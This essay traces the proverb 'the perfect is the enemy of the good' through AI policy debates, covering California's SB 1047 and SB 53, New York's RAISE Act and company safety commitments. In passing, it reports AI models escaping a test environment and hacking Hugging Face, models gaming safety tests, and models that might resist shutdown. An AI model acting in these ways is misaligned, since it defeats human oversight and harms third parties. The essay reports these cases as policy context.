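# "The perfect is the enemy of the good" in arguments about AI policy

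## Where the saying comes from and what it argues

The proverb "The perfect is the enemy of the good" means that people shouldn't reject a useful improvement because it falls short of an ideal one. People have applied it to software releases and peace treaties, and more recently to AI. In AI policy, people mostly use this argument, often without quoting the proverb, to defend a limited law or a company promise against critics who want something tougher.

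Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each would have to publish a frontier safety policy, which is a plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards. Some safety campaigners oppose the bill because it provides for no outside inspectors and its fines are small. The sponsor replies that a bill with inspectors cannot pass, that published plans would at least let outsiders see what the companies intend, and that the legislature can always strengthen the law later. This reply spells out the argument behind the saying, and it makes three claims, any of which could be false. The sponsor's bill is a *partial measure*, meaning a law, promise or safeguard that addresses only some of the danger it is aimed at. The bill with inspectors, which the critics want instead, is the *stronger measure*.

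### From an Italian proverb to Voltaire

People usually attribute the saying to Voltaire, the French writer and philosopher (1694–1778). He made it famous but never claimed to have invented it. He quotes it in Italian in one place and credits an unnamed wise Italian in another. Wiktionary's entry for *perfect is the enemy of good* gives the original as the proverb *il meglio è nemico del bene*, "the better is the enemy of the good".

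A similar idea appeared earlier in English. In Shakespeare's *King Lear* (1606), the Duke of Albany warns that "striving to better, oft we mar what's well", and the speaker of Sonnet 103 asks whether it is not sinful to spoil a good subject by trying to mend it. In both, someone ruins a good thing by trying to improve it. That is a real hazard, but it differs from the one in the AI example, where the critics vote the bill down without changing it.

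Montesquieu had written a stronger version by about 1726, calling the best "the mortal enemy of the good" (*le mortel ennemi du bien*). It appears in his private notebooks, the *Pensées*, which few people can have seen. Catherine Volpilhac-Auger describes the *Pensées* as a three-volume manuscript collection of reflections and does not count it among his works. In the introduction to his English translation, *My Thoughts* (2012), Henry Clark writes that Montesquieu kept the notebooks from about 1720 until his death in 1755, and that a few entries were printed in the eighteenth century but most came to light only in the twentieth. So Voltaire probably did not take the line from Montesquieu. It is simpler to suppose that both men knew the Italian proverb.

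Voltaire used the saying at least three times. He first wrote it in Italian, as *il meglio è l'inimico del bene*, in a letter to the Duc de Richelieu. The *Quotations about* page on perfectionism at WIST, an online quotation collection, dates the letter to 18 June 1743. He used the Italian again in "Art dramatique", an article on the theatre, and put the proverb into French verse in his 1772 poem "La Bégueule".

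Popular reference pages often get the date of the article wrong. Both WIST and Wiktionary place "Art dramatique" in Voltaire's *Dictionnaire philosophique*, which was published in 1764. The article appeared in 1770, in the second volume of a later work, the *Questions sur l'Encyclopédie*. According to Wikipedia's *Questions sur l'Encyclopédie* article, the Geneva publisher Cramer brought out the first edition in nine volumes between 1770 and 1772. The confusion goes back to the first collected edition after Voltaire's death, printed at Kehl between 1784 and 1789. Mervaud (2018), in *L’encyclopédisme des Questions sur l’Encyclopédie de Voltaire*, explains that the Kehl editors merged his alphabetical articles under the single title *Dictionnaire philosophique*, and that until recently every later editor followed them. A reader who finds "Art dramatique" in a nineteenth-century *Dictionnaire*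 will naturally date it to 1764. The Phrase Finder's *Perfect is the enemy of good* lists the saying in both the 1764 book and the *Questions*, which looks like one article counted twice. The same page also misattributes the lines from Sonnet 103 to *King Lear*.

### What Voltaire's poem warns against

"La Bégueule" (roughly, "the prude" or "the fusspot") is a comic fairy tale about a woman whom nothing can please. Arsène is young, beautiful and rich. She lives in Paris and has an attentive husband, tolerable in-laws and plenty of suppers and plays to go to, but she despises all of it. The harder people try to please her, the more scornful she becomes, until her admirers leave. She tells her godmother, the fairy Aline, that she is bored, and begs to live in the fairy's palace.

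The fairy Aline takes Arsène to the palace in a flying chariot, gives her absolute power over it and leaves on an errand to America. Arsène eats from diamond dishes and has twenty jewelled carriages at her disposal. But every day brings the same banquet and serenade, and she enjoys them less each time, until she can't bear it and climbs out through a gap in the wall. The palace vanishes behind her. At nightfall she is in a wilderness full of bears and panthers, alone except for a charcoal-burner, who offers her bacon, eggs and a share of his only bed, and forces a kiss on her. The poem hints that he does worse before Aline arrives, "perhaps a little late". Aline tells her that nothing is more dangerous than leaving what is good in order to be better off. Arsène goes home, learns to be agreeable and takes a discreet young lover.

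Nearly everyone who quotes the poem stops after the opening couplet, in which the wise Italian says that the best is the enemy of the good. Voltaire continues the sentence by granting that people can grow in prudence, goodness of heart, talents and knowledge (*science*), and he tells his readers to seek the best in those things. "Everywhere else", he says, they should avoid the chimera, and a person in a happy position should stay there and keep what he has.

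The statistician Sharon Lohr draws on these lines in *Is the Perfect Really the Enemy of the Good?* She had heard several speakers use the proverb to excuse data they had collected because it was easy to get, saying it was imperfect but "fit for use". She answers that Voltaire was talking about possessions and contentment, and that he listed science among the things in which one should aim for the best. The rest of his verse supports her. In another of his tales, a restless woman called Thélème, or Desire, searches the court, a convent and the theatres for her lost lover Macare, or Happiness, and finds him at home beside her bed. He agrees to stay if she never asks for more than he gives.

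On this reading, the poem is awkward for the sponsor of a weak AI bill to cite. Arsène already has the good thing and leaves it, whereas the legislature has only been offered one. The critics who want inspectors are also asking for more prudence, the first item on Voltaire's list of exceptions. This doesn't show that the sponsor is wrong, since a proverb can be sound advice on matters its author never considered, but the modern argument needs its own reasons and can't rely on Voltaire's authority.

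### From "better" to "perfect"

The French *le mieux* can mean "the better" or "the best", but not quite "the perfect". Wiktionary lists English versions with all three words and treats "perfect" as a variant of the older "best". The change to "perfect" makes the saying much easier to misuse. Hardly anyone who calls an AI bill too weak is asking for a perfect one. They want improvements such as inspectors, or fines large enough for a rich company to notice. "The better is the enemy of the good" would describe these people fairly and leave open whether the better bill could pass. Calling what they want "perfect" implies that it couldn't, because perfection is out of reach.

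How hard perfection is to achieve also depends on who defines it. Lohr's standard is demanding but achievable. She calls a statistic perfect if it is as accurate as its producer says it is, even if it isn't exact. For example, 95 percent of a statistician's 95 percent confidence intervals should contain the true value.

Franklin Roosevelt warned against "perfectionism" in his January 1945 message to Congress, which WIST reprints. He wrote that it could obstruct the way to peace as surely as isolationism or imperialism. He argued that America's retreat from the world after 1918 had begun with complaints about the alleged imperfections of the peace settlement, and that the country then chose international anarchy over cooperation with nations that did not think exactly as it did.

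Roosevelt's example is a strong case for the saying, but the history is less tidy than he made it. In March 1920 the Senate voted on the Treaty of Versailles with a set of reservations attached. President Wilson, who had been the chief American negotiator of the treaty, urged his own party to vote no because he thought he could get it through later without the reservations. It fell seven votes short. Some senators would have rejected any version, but Wilson turned down a compromise because he misjudged his chances of getting the whole treaty, and that mistake doesn't seem well described as perfectionism.

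### Sayings that agree and sayings that do not

Other proverbs give the same advice for different reasons. John Heywood's 1546 collection of English proverbs includes "better is half a loaf than no bread". This applies only when the alternative is no bread, so it doesn't help someone who could get a whole loaf by waiting an hour. Heywood also includes an early form of "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush", with ten birds instead of two. In this case the better outcome is possible, but the proverb implies that the odds of getting it are too low.

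Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of British radar before the Second World War, applied the idea to deadlines. In his memoir *Three Steps to Victory* (1957), he advocated what he called the "cult of the imperfect". He wrote that the armed forces should have the third-best design because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes". Britain's first chain of radar stations was crude, but it was working when the war began. The advice depends on a deadline that the designers cannot move and a third-best design that works. It also helps if using the crude version does not stop anyone from building a better one, which was the case with radar.

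The opposing saying, "the good is always the enemy of the best", comes from *My Utmost for His Highest*, a 1927 book of daily readings by the Scottish preacher Oswald Chambers. Chambers meant that a believer who settles for a respectable choice will stop short of a holy one. The business writer Jim Collins opened *Good to Great* (2001) with a secular version, "Good is the enemy of great", and argued that America lacks great schools mainly because it has good ones. Both men think that people who get a tolerable result lose the will to improve on it. If they are right about legislatures, a weak AI law does damage that isn't visible in its text, because members who voted for it feel that they have dealt with AI and move on to something else.

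The last of the opposing sayings is that nobody can cross a chasm in two jumps. Quotation books usually credit it to David Lloyd George, a British prime minister during the First World War. It applies where half the effort achieves nothing. Some AI safeguards may be like this. If ten companies each hold an equally dangerous model, a rule that secures nine of the models gives much less than nine tenths of the protection, because thieves who want one can still steal the tenth. But a rule that makes companies report serious accidents is useful even if some of them don't comply, because people can learn something from each report by itself.

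These sayings contradict one another only if they are all meant to apply everywhere. Heywood's loaf and Lloyd George's chasm each describe some situations well, so people debating a bill have to work out which one it resembles.

### The error that the saying charges

Economists call the mistake that the saying warns against the *nirvana fallacy*. The name comes from Harold Demsetz's 1969 article "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint". Demsetz complained that much writing on public policy compared an existing, imperfect institution with an ideal norm and declared the institution a failure when it did not match. He called this the nirvana approach. He wanted economists to compare institutions with each other, so that "the relevant choice is between alternative real institutional arrangements".

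In the simplest cases, someone dismisses a measure because it doesn't fully solve a problem. For example, seat belts prevent some deaths, and nobody promised they would prevent all, but someone might still call them pointless because people will die in car crashes anyway. Similarly, someone might call an AI testing requirement worthless because a clever enough model could hide its abilities from the testers. Even if a model could do that, testing might still catch something, and anyone who makes the objection still has to say what should happen instead and how well that would work.

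Demsetz was criticizing a paper in which Kenneth Arrow argued that free markets invest too little in invention and that government should make up the shortfall. Demsetz thought the nirvana approach had led Arrow into a second error, which he named "the grass is always greener". Arrow had shown that markets fall short of an ideal, then turned to government without checking whether a real government would do better. The same error is common in AI policy. A critic lists the ways in which a company's promises fall short and concludes that a regulator should take over, assuming that the regulator would be well staffed and not captured by the industry. By Demsetz's test, the critic should describe the regulator that the legislature would actually set up and fund.

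The same test applies to people who use the saying, though they tend to forget it. Rejecting a partial measure because a stronger one is available is not a fallacy, because that is the comparison Demsetz asked for. A sponsor who compares a bill only with doing nothing leaves out a real alternative, and almost any bill looks good by that standard. The charge of perfectionism is therefore justified only if someone has shown that the stronger measure is unachievable, or at least unlikely. Showing that takes evidence about votes, money and public opinion, which the proverb doesn't provide.

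### The argument as a rule

A small calculation makes the structure plain. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for an actual bill.

Let W be the value of the partial measure and S the value of the stronger one, with zero as the value of having neither. Let r be the chance of getting the stronger measure if the partial one is rejected, and a the chance of getting it later if the partial one is accepted. Rejecting brings S with probability r and otherwise nothing, so it is worth rS on average. Accepting brings W for certain, and with probability a the stronger measure later replaces it and adds the difference, S − W. The *acceptance rule* is therefore to accept when

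W + a(S − W) > rS.

Take a partial measure worth 40 and a stronger one worth 100.

| Situation | r | a | Value of accepting | Value of rejecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting leaves the odds of the stronger measure unchanged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 50 | Accept |
| Accepting cuts those odds sharply | 0.5 | 0.1 | 46 | 50 | Reject |
| The stronger measure is unlikely, and accepting rules it out | 0.3 | 0 | 40 | 30 | Accept |

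The first row is the case that people who use the saying have in mind. If accepting a partial measure doesn't reduce the stronger measure's chances, any partial measure with some value is worth taking. The second row is the case that Collins and Chambers worry about, where accepting does reduce those chances. The reduction has to be fairly large to change the answer. With these values and r at 0.5, accepting is the better choice until a falls to one in six. In the third row, accepting rules out the stronger measure but is still the better choice, because that measure was unlikely to pass anyway. When a is zero, refusing is better only if r is greater than W divided by S, which is 0.4 here. The same calculation applies to the bird in the hand. Someone who says it is worth two in the bush is assuming that the chance of catching both is no better than even.

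The size of W matters as well. If the partial measure is worth 10 instead of 40, and r is still 0.5, accepting it is a mistake if a falls below about 0.44, so a weak measure is worth accepting only if it barely reduces the chance of a strong one. W can also be negative, for instance if an ineffective law persuades the public that somebody is monitoring the companies when nobody is. With W at −10 and both chances at 0.5, accepting is worth 45 and rejecting 50, so rejecting is better even though the measure doesn't reduce the chance of a stronger one.

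The rule has no term for time, so Watson-Watt's point has to enter through S, since a law that arrives after the disaster it was meant to prevent is worth little, however well drafted. The rule also doesn't assume that a is smaller than r. A first law can train officials and produce evidence that makes a second one easier to pass, and then accepting is better than the table suggests. People who accept the rule can still disagree completely about a particular bill, because they will put different numbers into it. Most disputes that involve the saying seem to be of this kind, with both sides sharing the aim but differing over what the legislature will do next.

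The next three sections examine r, W and a in turn. The first covers the chance of a better law, with California's vetoed bill SB 1047 as the main case. The second covers the value of partial measures, including voluntary commitments by AI companies. The third covers whether a weak measure blocks a stronger one, a question that is most pressing when a federal law would override state laws.

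## Is a better law on offer? California's SB 1047 and the bills that followed

The claim that nothing better is on offer is usually impossible to check, because nobody sees what would have happened after the other decision. SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models, comes closer to a test than most cases because people on both sides had written down their predictions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and within fifteen months California and New York had both enacted laws on the same subject.

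### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, aimed the bill at "critical harms". These were chiefly mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from crimes by poorly supervised models. The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), left out almost every startup. It covered only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million retraining.

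Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety plan. The developer could choose what went into the plan but had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release one that did. The bill also required an outside audit of compliance every year from 2026, and reports of safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that just met the cost threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

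Earlier drafts of SB 1047 were tougher. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that the August 2024 amendments had broken his heart. He passed on a list by the ethicist Carissa Véliz of what the bill had lost, including a new state agency, certification of safety tests under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general's power to sue over negligence before a catastrophe. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the agency survived "in all but name". Both had a point, because the amendments abolished the proposed Frontier Model Division but the final text set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. Véliz's list also omits that the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before anyone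 was hurt.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe and should require safety protocols. But he objected to regulating models based on their size and cost. The bill would not cover small, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". It also applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Newsom directly rejected the argument behind the saying, writing that he did not agree that "we must settle for" a solution that lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He thought something better was available and promised to work on it.

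TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reprints Wiener's response that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The first complaint, taken alone, comes close to the nirvana fallacy, since a rule for large models leaves small ones no less regulated than before. The second is harder to dismiss, because if the bill burdened harmless uses, a better-targeted bill could avoid that burden.

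### The case for signing an imperfect bill

Most supporters conceded that the bill had flaws or gaps. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". In a *Fortune* article a week later, Bengio (2024) argued that the legislature should amend the bill further to address the industry's main concerns instead of abandoning it.

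The AI company Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill and got about half of them. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It valued the duty to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, because at the time nothing stopped a company from misrepresenting its own tests. It still worried about unclear auditing rules and the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought the federal government was in theory the right body to handle these risks, but it doubted that Congress would act in time, and it thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years.

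Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his own role in a long post in December 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he wrote that all the big AI companies detested the bill, and that he had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one of them was neutral. He therefore drafted several alternative structures for the bill himself, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and later phoned the governor. Amodei was defending his company's lobbying record, so his account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, he gave up some of the bill's strength to improve its chance of becoming law. Newsom vetoed the weakened bill anyway, for reasons that had little to do with the parts Anthropic had changed.

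Marcus supported the weakened bill but said it wouldn't be nearly enough. He thought that even if nobody ever paid a penalty under it, it would remind companies that they were liable for carelessness. He also predicted that if the bill failed, people would conclude that Big Tech always wins, and later state and federal efforts would suffer.

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, made a different prediction in *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, published in the *Los Angeles Times* while the bill was on Newsom's desk. He argued that a company stuck with a law it considers defective has good reason to help fix it. After a veto, the same company would be content with no law and have little incentive to work on another.

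In this fight, people seem to have made the argument behind the saying far more often than they quoted it. Marcus, Lin and Anthropic all made the argument without quoting the saying. Lin wrote of "accepting an imperfect bill". Accountable AI's newsletter post *SB 1047*, whose writer was at first persuaded by the critics, includes the line "It’s not perfect — no regulation is".

### The case that the bill was bad

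Ball thought the bill would do harm. He asked readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with their machines. He expected the new board to lack expertise and be open to political pressure, and its guidelines to become rules. The bill also required companies to meet safety standards that did not yet exist. He was most concerned about developers who release their models openly for anyone to modify, who might be held responsible for what other people did with those models.

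Some of this overstates the bill's reach. Ball warned that almost any model could be tricked into giving precise instructions for a cyberattack, but the bill counted only attacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and it excluded information that was easy to find elsewhere. He was right, though, that a developer could write a good safety plan, follow it and still lose in court. He had wanted the plan to largely settle whether a company was liable, but the final bill made the plan's quality "relevant but not conclusive".

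The dispute over drafting also reflected a deeper disagreement about evidence. Ball granted that if models became dangerous enough, the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to respond. But he did not believe that they had, and he thought lawmakers should act on known facts rather than guesses about a technology whose course was uncertain.

John Bailey (2024) welcomed the veto on similar grounds in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. He compared the bill's liability rules to penalizing carmakers for accidents, and argued that slowing AI also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for new drugs. He hoped policymakers would now fund research, demand more transparency and build agreement among developers, academics and the public.

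The saying is no answer to Ball or Bailey, because it assumes that the measure does some good. In terms of the acceptance rule, they thought W was negative or close to it, and a bill like that isn't worth having even if nothing better ever comes. The saying is a better fit for Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founders of a group that campaigns for AI transparency, who complained in *California SB 1047* (2024) that lobbyists had turned a watchdog into a lapdog.

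### Salib's argument for the RAISE Act

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, set out the supporters' reasoning most fully in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (June 2025), just after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The act required companies that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion of damage. Salib asks why writers who think AI could cause such disasters keep opposing the bills meant to prevent them. His examples are Kevin Frazier, who had just criticized RAISE, and Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had jointly called for federal law to override state AI laws.

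Frazier had objected that the fines were too small for big companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general was short of resources, that key words were vague, and that there might not be enough auditors. Salib accepts much of this but replies that all laws contain vague terms and all regulators have limited budgets, so objections of this kind would defeat any law. He argues that critics should ask how a bill compares with others, and he thinks RAISE and SB 1047 do well by the critics' own standards. Both bills exempted companies that spend less than $100 million on training, let developers choose their own safeguards, and ruled out private lawsuits.

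Salib then argues that holding out would make sense only if critics could describe a better law and give some reason to expect it from Congress, and he finds little of either. He thinks most AI bills are so badly written that a random federal one would probably be worse than RAISE, and he notes that the Trump administration was openly hostile to safety regulation. The critics also feared a patchwork of conflicting state laws, but Salib replies that a first law has no others to conflict with, and that Congress could still step in if bad ones multiplied. Since four years is "an eternity" in AI, he recommends taking the law on offer, which amounts to putting r close to zero.

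This argument works better against Frazier than against Ball. Salib's puzzle arises only for people who agree that a law on catastrophic risk is needed now, and Ball said in 2024 that the evidence for one was missing. An objection that applies to every law can also weigh more against some laws than others. For example, vague wording matters more in a law that exposes a company to large damages than in one that requires it to publish a document.

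None of the three seems to have replied to Salib directly. Frazier kept criticizing state AI laws in testimony to a House committee that September, drawing on Hamilton and Madison. Ball's later comments come closer to an answer. By then California was considering SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener with no liability rules and no new board. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports Ball's view that the bill would not calm most people's fears about AI, but "that doesn’t mean the bill isn’t worth doing". Ball could evidently accept an imperfect law once it dropped the parts he thought harmful, which counts against the charge that his objections would rule out any law.

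### What California got a year later

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on the report, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million |
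| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care | None |
| Release of a model that poses unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 to 30 percent of training cost | $1 million per violation |

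SB 53 kept the published plans, the incident reports and some protection for whistleblowers, but dropped most of the requirements that would have forced a careless company to change its behavior. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks. A company can also abandon a commitment by publishing a new version of its plan.

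Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't explain these cuts. He had objected that SB 1047 ignored small models, but SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so it covers fewer developers. He had also asked for a law informed by experts. The July 2025 analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed carrying out the working group's recommendation on outside assessments through yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the audits in early September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the final text also protects fewer whistleblowers. It covers employees whose job is to manage safety risks, whereas SB 1047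 had covered a developer's employees generally and some contractors and advisers.

So the veto produced a weaker law, at least by the standards of those who wanted SB 1047, though Ball could reasonably call it a better one. The weaker law was able to pass, but the legislature had already passed SB 1047, and the governor was the only obstacle left. People who said in 2024 that a bill like SB 1047 was not achievable were therefore predicting that Newsom would not sign it.

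The other forecasts had mixed results. Marcus was wrong that nobody would bother again. Legislators in California, New York and Michigan came back with bills that concentrated on transparency and dealt less with liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Lin was right about the companies' incentives. The California Chamber of Commerce had greeted the veto with a statement that called safety regulation "critical" and looked forward to new standards the next year. When those standards came, it opposed them unless amended. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed up to a European code or a federal agreement instead. This reluctance weakened the law but did not prevent it, so the effect was smaller than Lin had feared. Bailey got the turn to transparency that he wanted, but nothing so far supports the suggestion in his article's title that the veto could lead to safer policies.

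### What happened to RAISE

When Salib wrote, the governor of New York had not yet signed RAISE. California's governor can only accept or reject a bill, but New York's can also ask for changes after the legislature has passed it, as the consultancy MultiState (2025) noted while RAISE was awaiting signature. Governor Kathy Hochul did so, and signed RAISE in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of its text with language modeled on SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Her office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures. The law keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, creates a small oversight office, and takes effect in January 2027.

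After their strong bill was vetoed, California's legislators wrote a new one, while New York's negotiated over the bill they already had. The two states ended up with much the same law, which suggests that a transparency law was the most either governor would sign in 2025, however hard anyone held out for more.

Salib had suggested that states would copy one good law instead of each writing its own, and New York did copy one, though it was California's. He was also right that Congress would offer nothing for a while, but the wait was shorter than he expected. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change of mood in Washington after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. By July, Bullock was assessing the Great American AI Act. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet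 proposed, but harmful on balance as written because it would override state laws. A critic who held out in June 2025 would have waited about a year for a serious federal proposal and would still have no federal law.

### What the delay cost

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its first duties would have applied in 2025, a year before SB 53's. Nobody can point to a disaster in 2025 that those duties would have prevented, and the delay mattered less than the loss of the provisions that SB 53 left out.

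In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although the July 2025 draft also covered financial or property damage. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A lawyer could dispute whether the hack met that last condition. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, so in this case SB 1047 would have added only a deadline and an official who had to receive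 the report, but another company could lawfully have stayed silent.

The break-in is also the kind of evidence Ball had asked for in 2024, just under two years earlier. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Lin had predicted that opponents would help repair a law once they were subject to it, and OpenAI did, but only after its own models had exposed the gap.

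## Does the partial measure do any good? Company promises and incomplete safeguards

SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, but the company decides what goes into the plan. Several companies had been publishing such plans since 2023, though no law required them to. The value of a law like this (W in the acceptance rule) therefore depends a good deal on what those plans have achieved.

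### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with each other and with governments, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports, research on harms to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies presented the commitments as a stopgap, saying they intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

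At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further. Each promised to publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that point. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a newsletter post Wildeford wrote at the Paris summit, lists new policies from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

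### Whether they kept the promises

The most thorough check of company promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies. They agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

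The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies were weakest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They averaged 34 percent on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and half of them scored zero. The low score on rewards is harder to excuse than the one on security, because a reward scheme only works if people know about it, while a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its weights.

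A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, so the company may have kept it privately. The scores can also be too generous. A published document shows only what a company says it does. Companies that made no images or audio also got credit for labelling them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

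The scores also don't show what the promises changed. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. W includes only the difference a promise makes, so a company could score well even if its promises were worth almost nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether the companies changed anything.

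Better disclosure would not solve the whole problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. A model may do well on a test of good behavior because it learned in training to game such tests. An auditor could then confirm that a company ran every promised test and still not know whether the model was safe.

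Outside experts with private access can see more, but they can't always share what they see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. As a result, readers can't check much of METR's reasoning for themselves.

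### How the promises changed

Since 2025 companies have added new dangers to their frontier safety policies and weakened their promises to stop. In September 2025 Google DeepMind expanded its policy to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist being shut down. But when OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

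Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026. Its original policy had committed it to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3 dropped the promise to slow down or stop on its own, though it also introduced regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz reprints the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) and reports that Dario Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility.

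Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. Anthropic wrote this document to comply with SB 53, so the legal duty to follow a published plan seems to apply to the weaker of its two plans.

Wasil (2023), in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, predicted that competition would defeat these policies. He argued that if a company needs two years to learn how to control a system and thinks its rival is two months behind, it will feel pressure to go ahead anyway. Anthropic rewrote its promise instead of breaking it, which is more honest, but it gave a reason much like the one Wasil predicted.

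The wording of a company's policy doesn't always predict what the company will do. Cotra notes that after a series of incidents in 2026 in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down months earlier.

### The case for promises and the charge against them

A company can adopt a promise in weeks, and lawmakers can learn from the results before they write rules. Wildeford argues that it is hard to write good rules for dangers that nobody understands well, and that bad rules can last. His example is the US environmental review law, which has held up clean energy projects for years. Aviation regulators, by contrast, built on safety standards that early airlines had already adopted through their industry associations. California similarly used SB 53 to turn AI companies' practice of publishing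 safety plans into a legal duty. Promises can also have legal force without a new law, because courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do.

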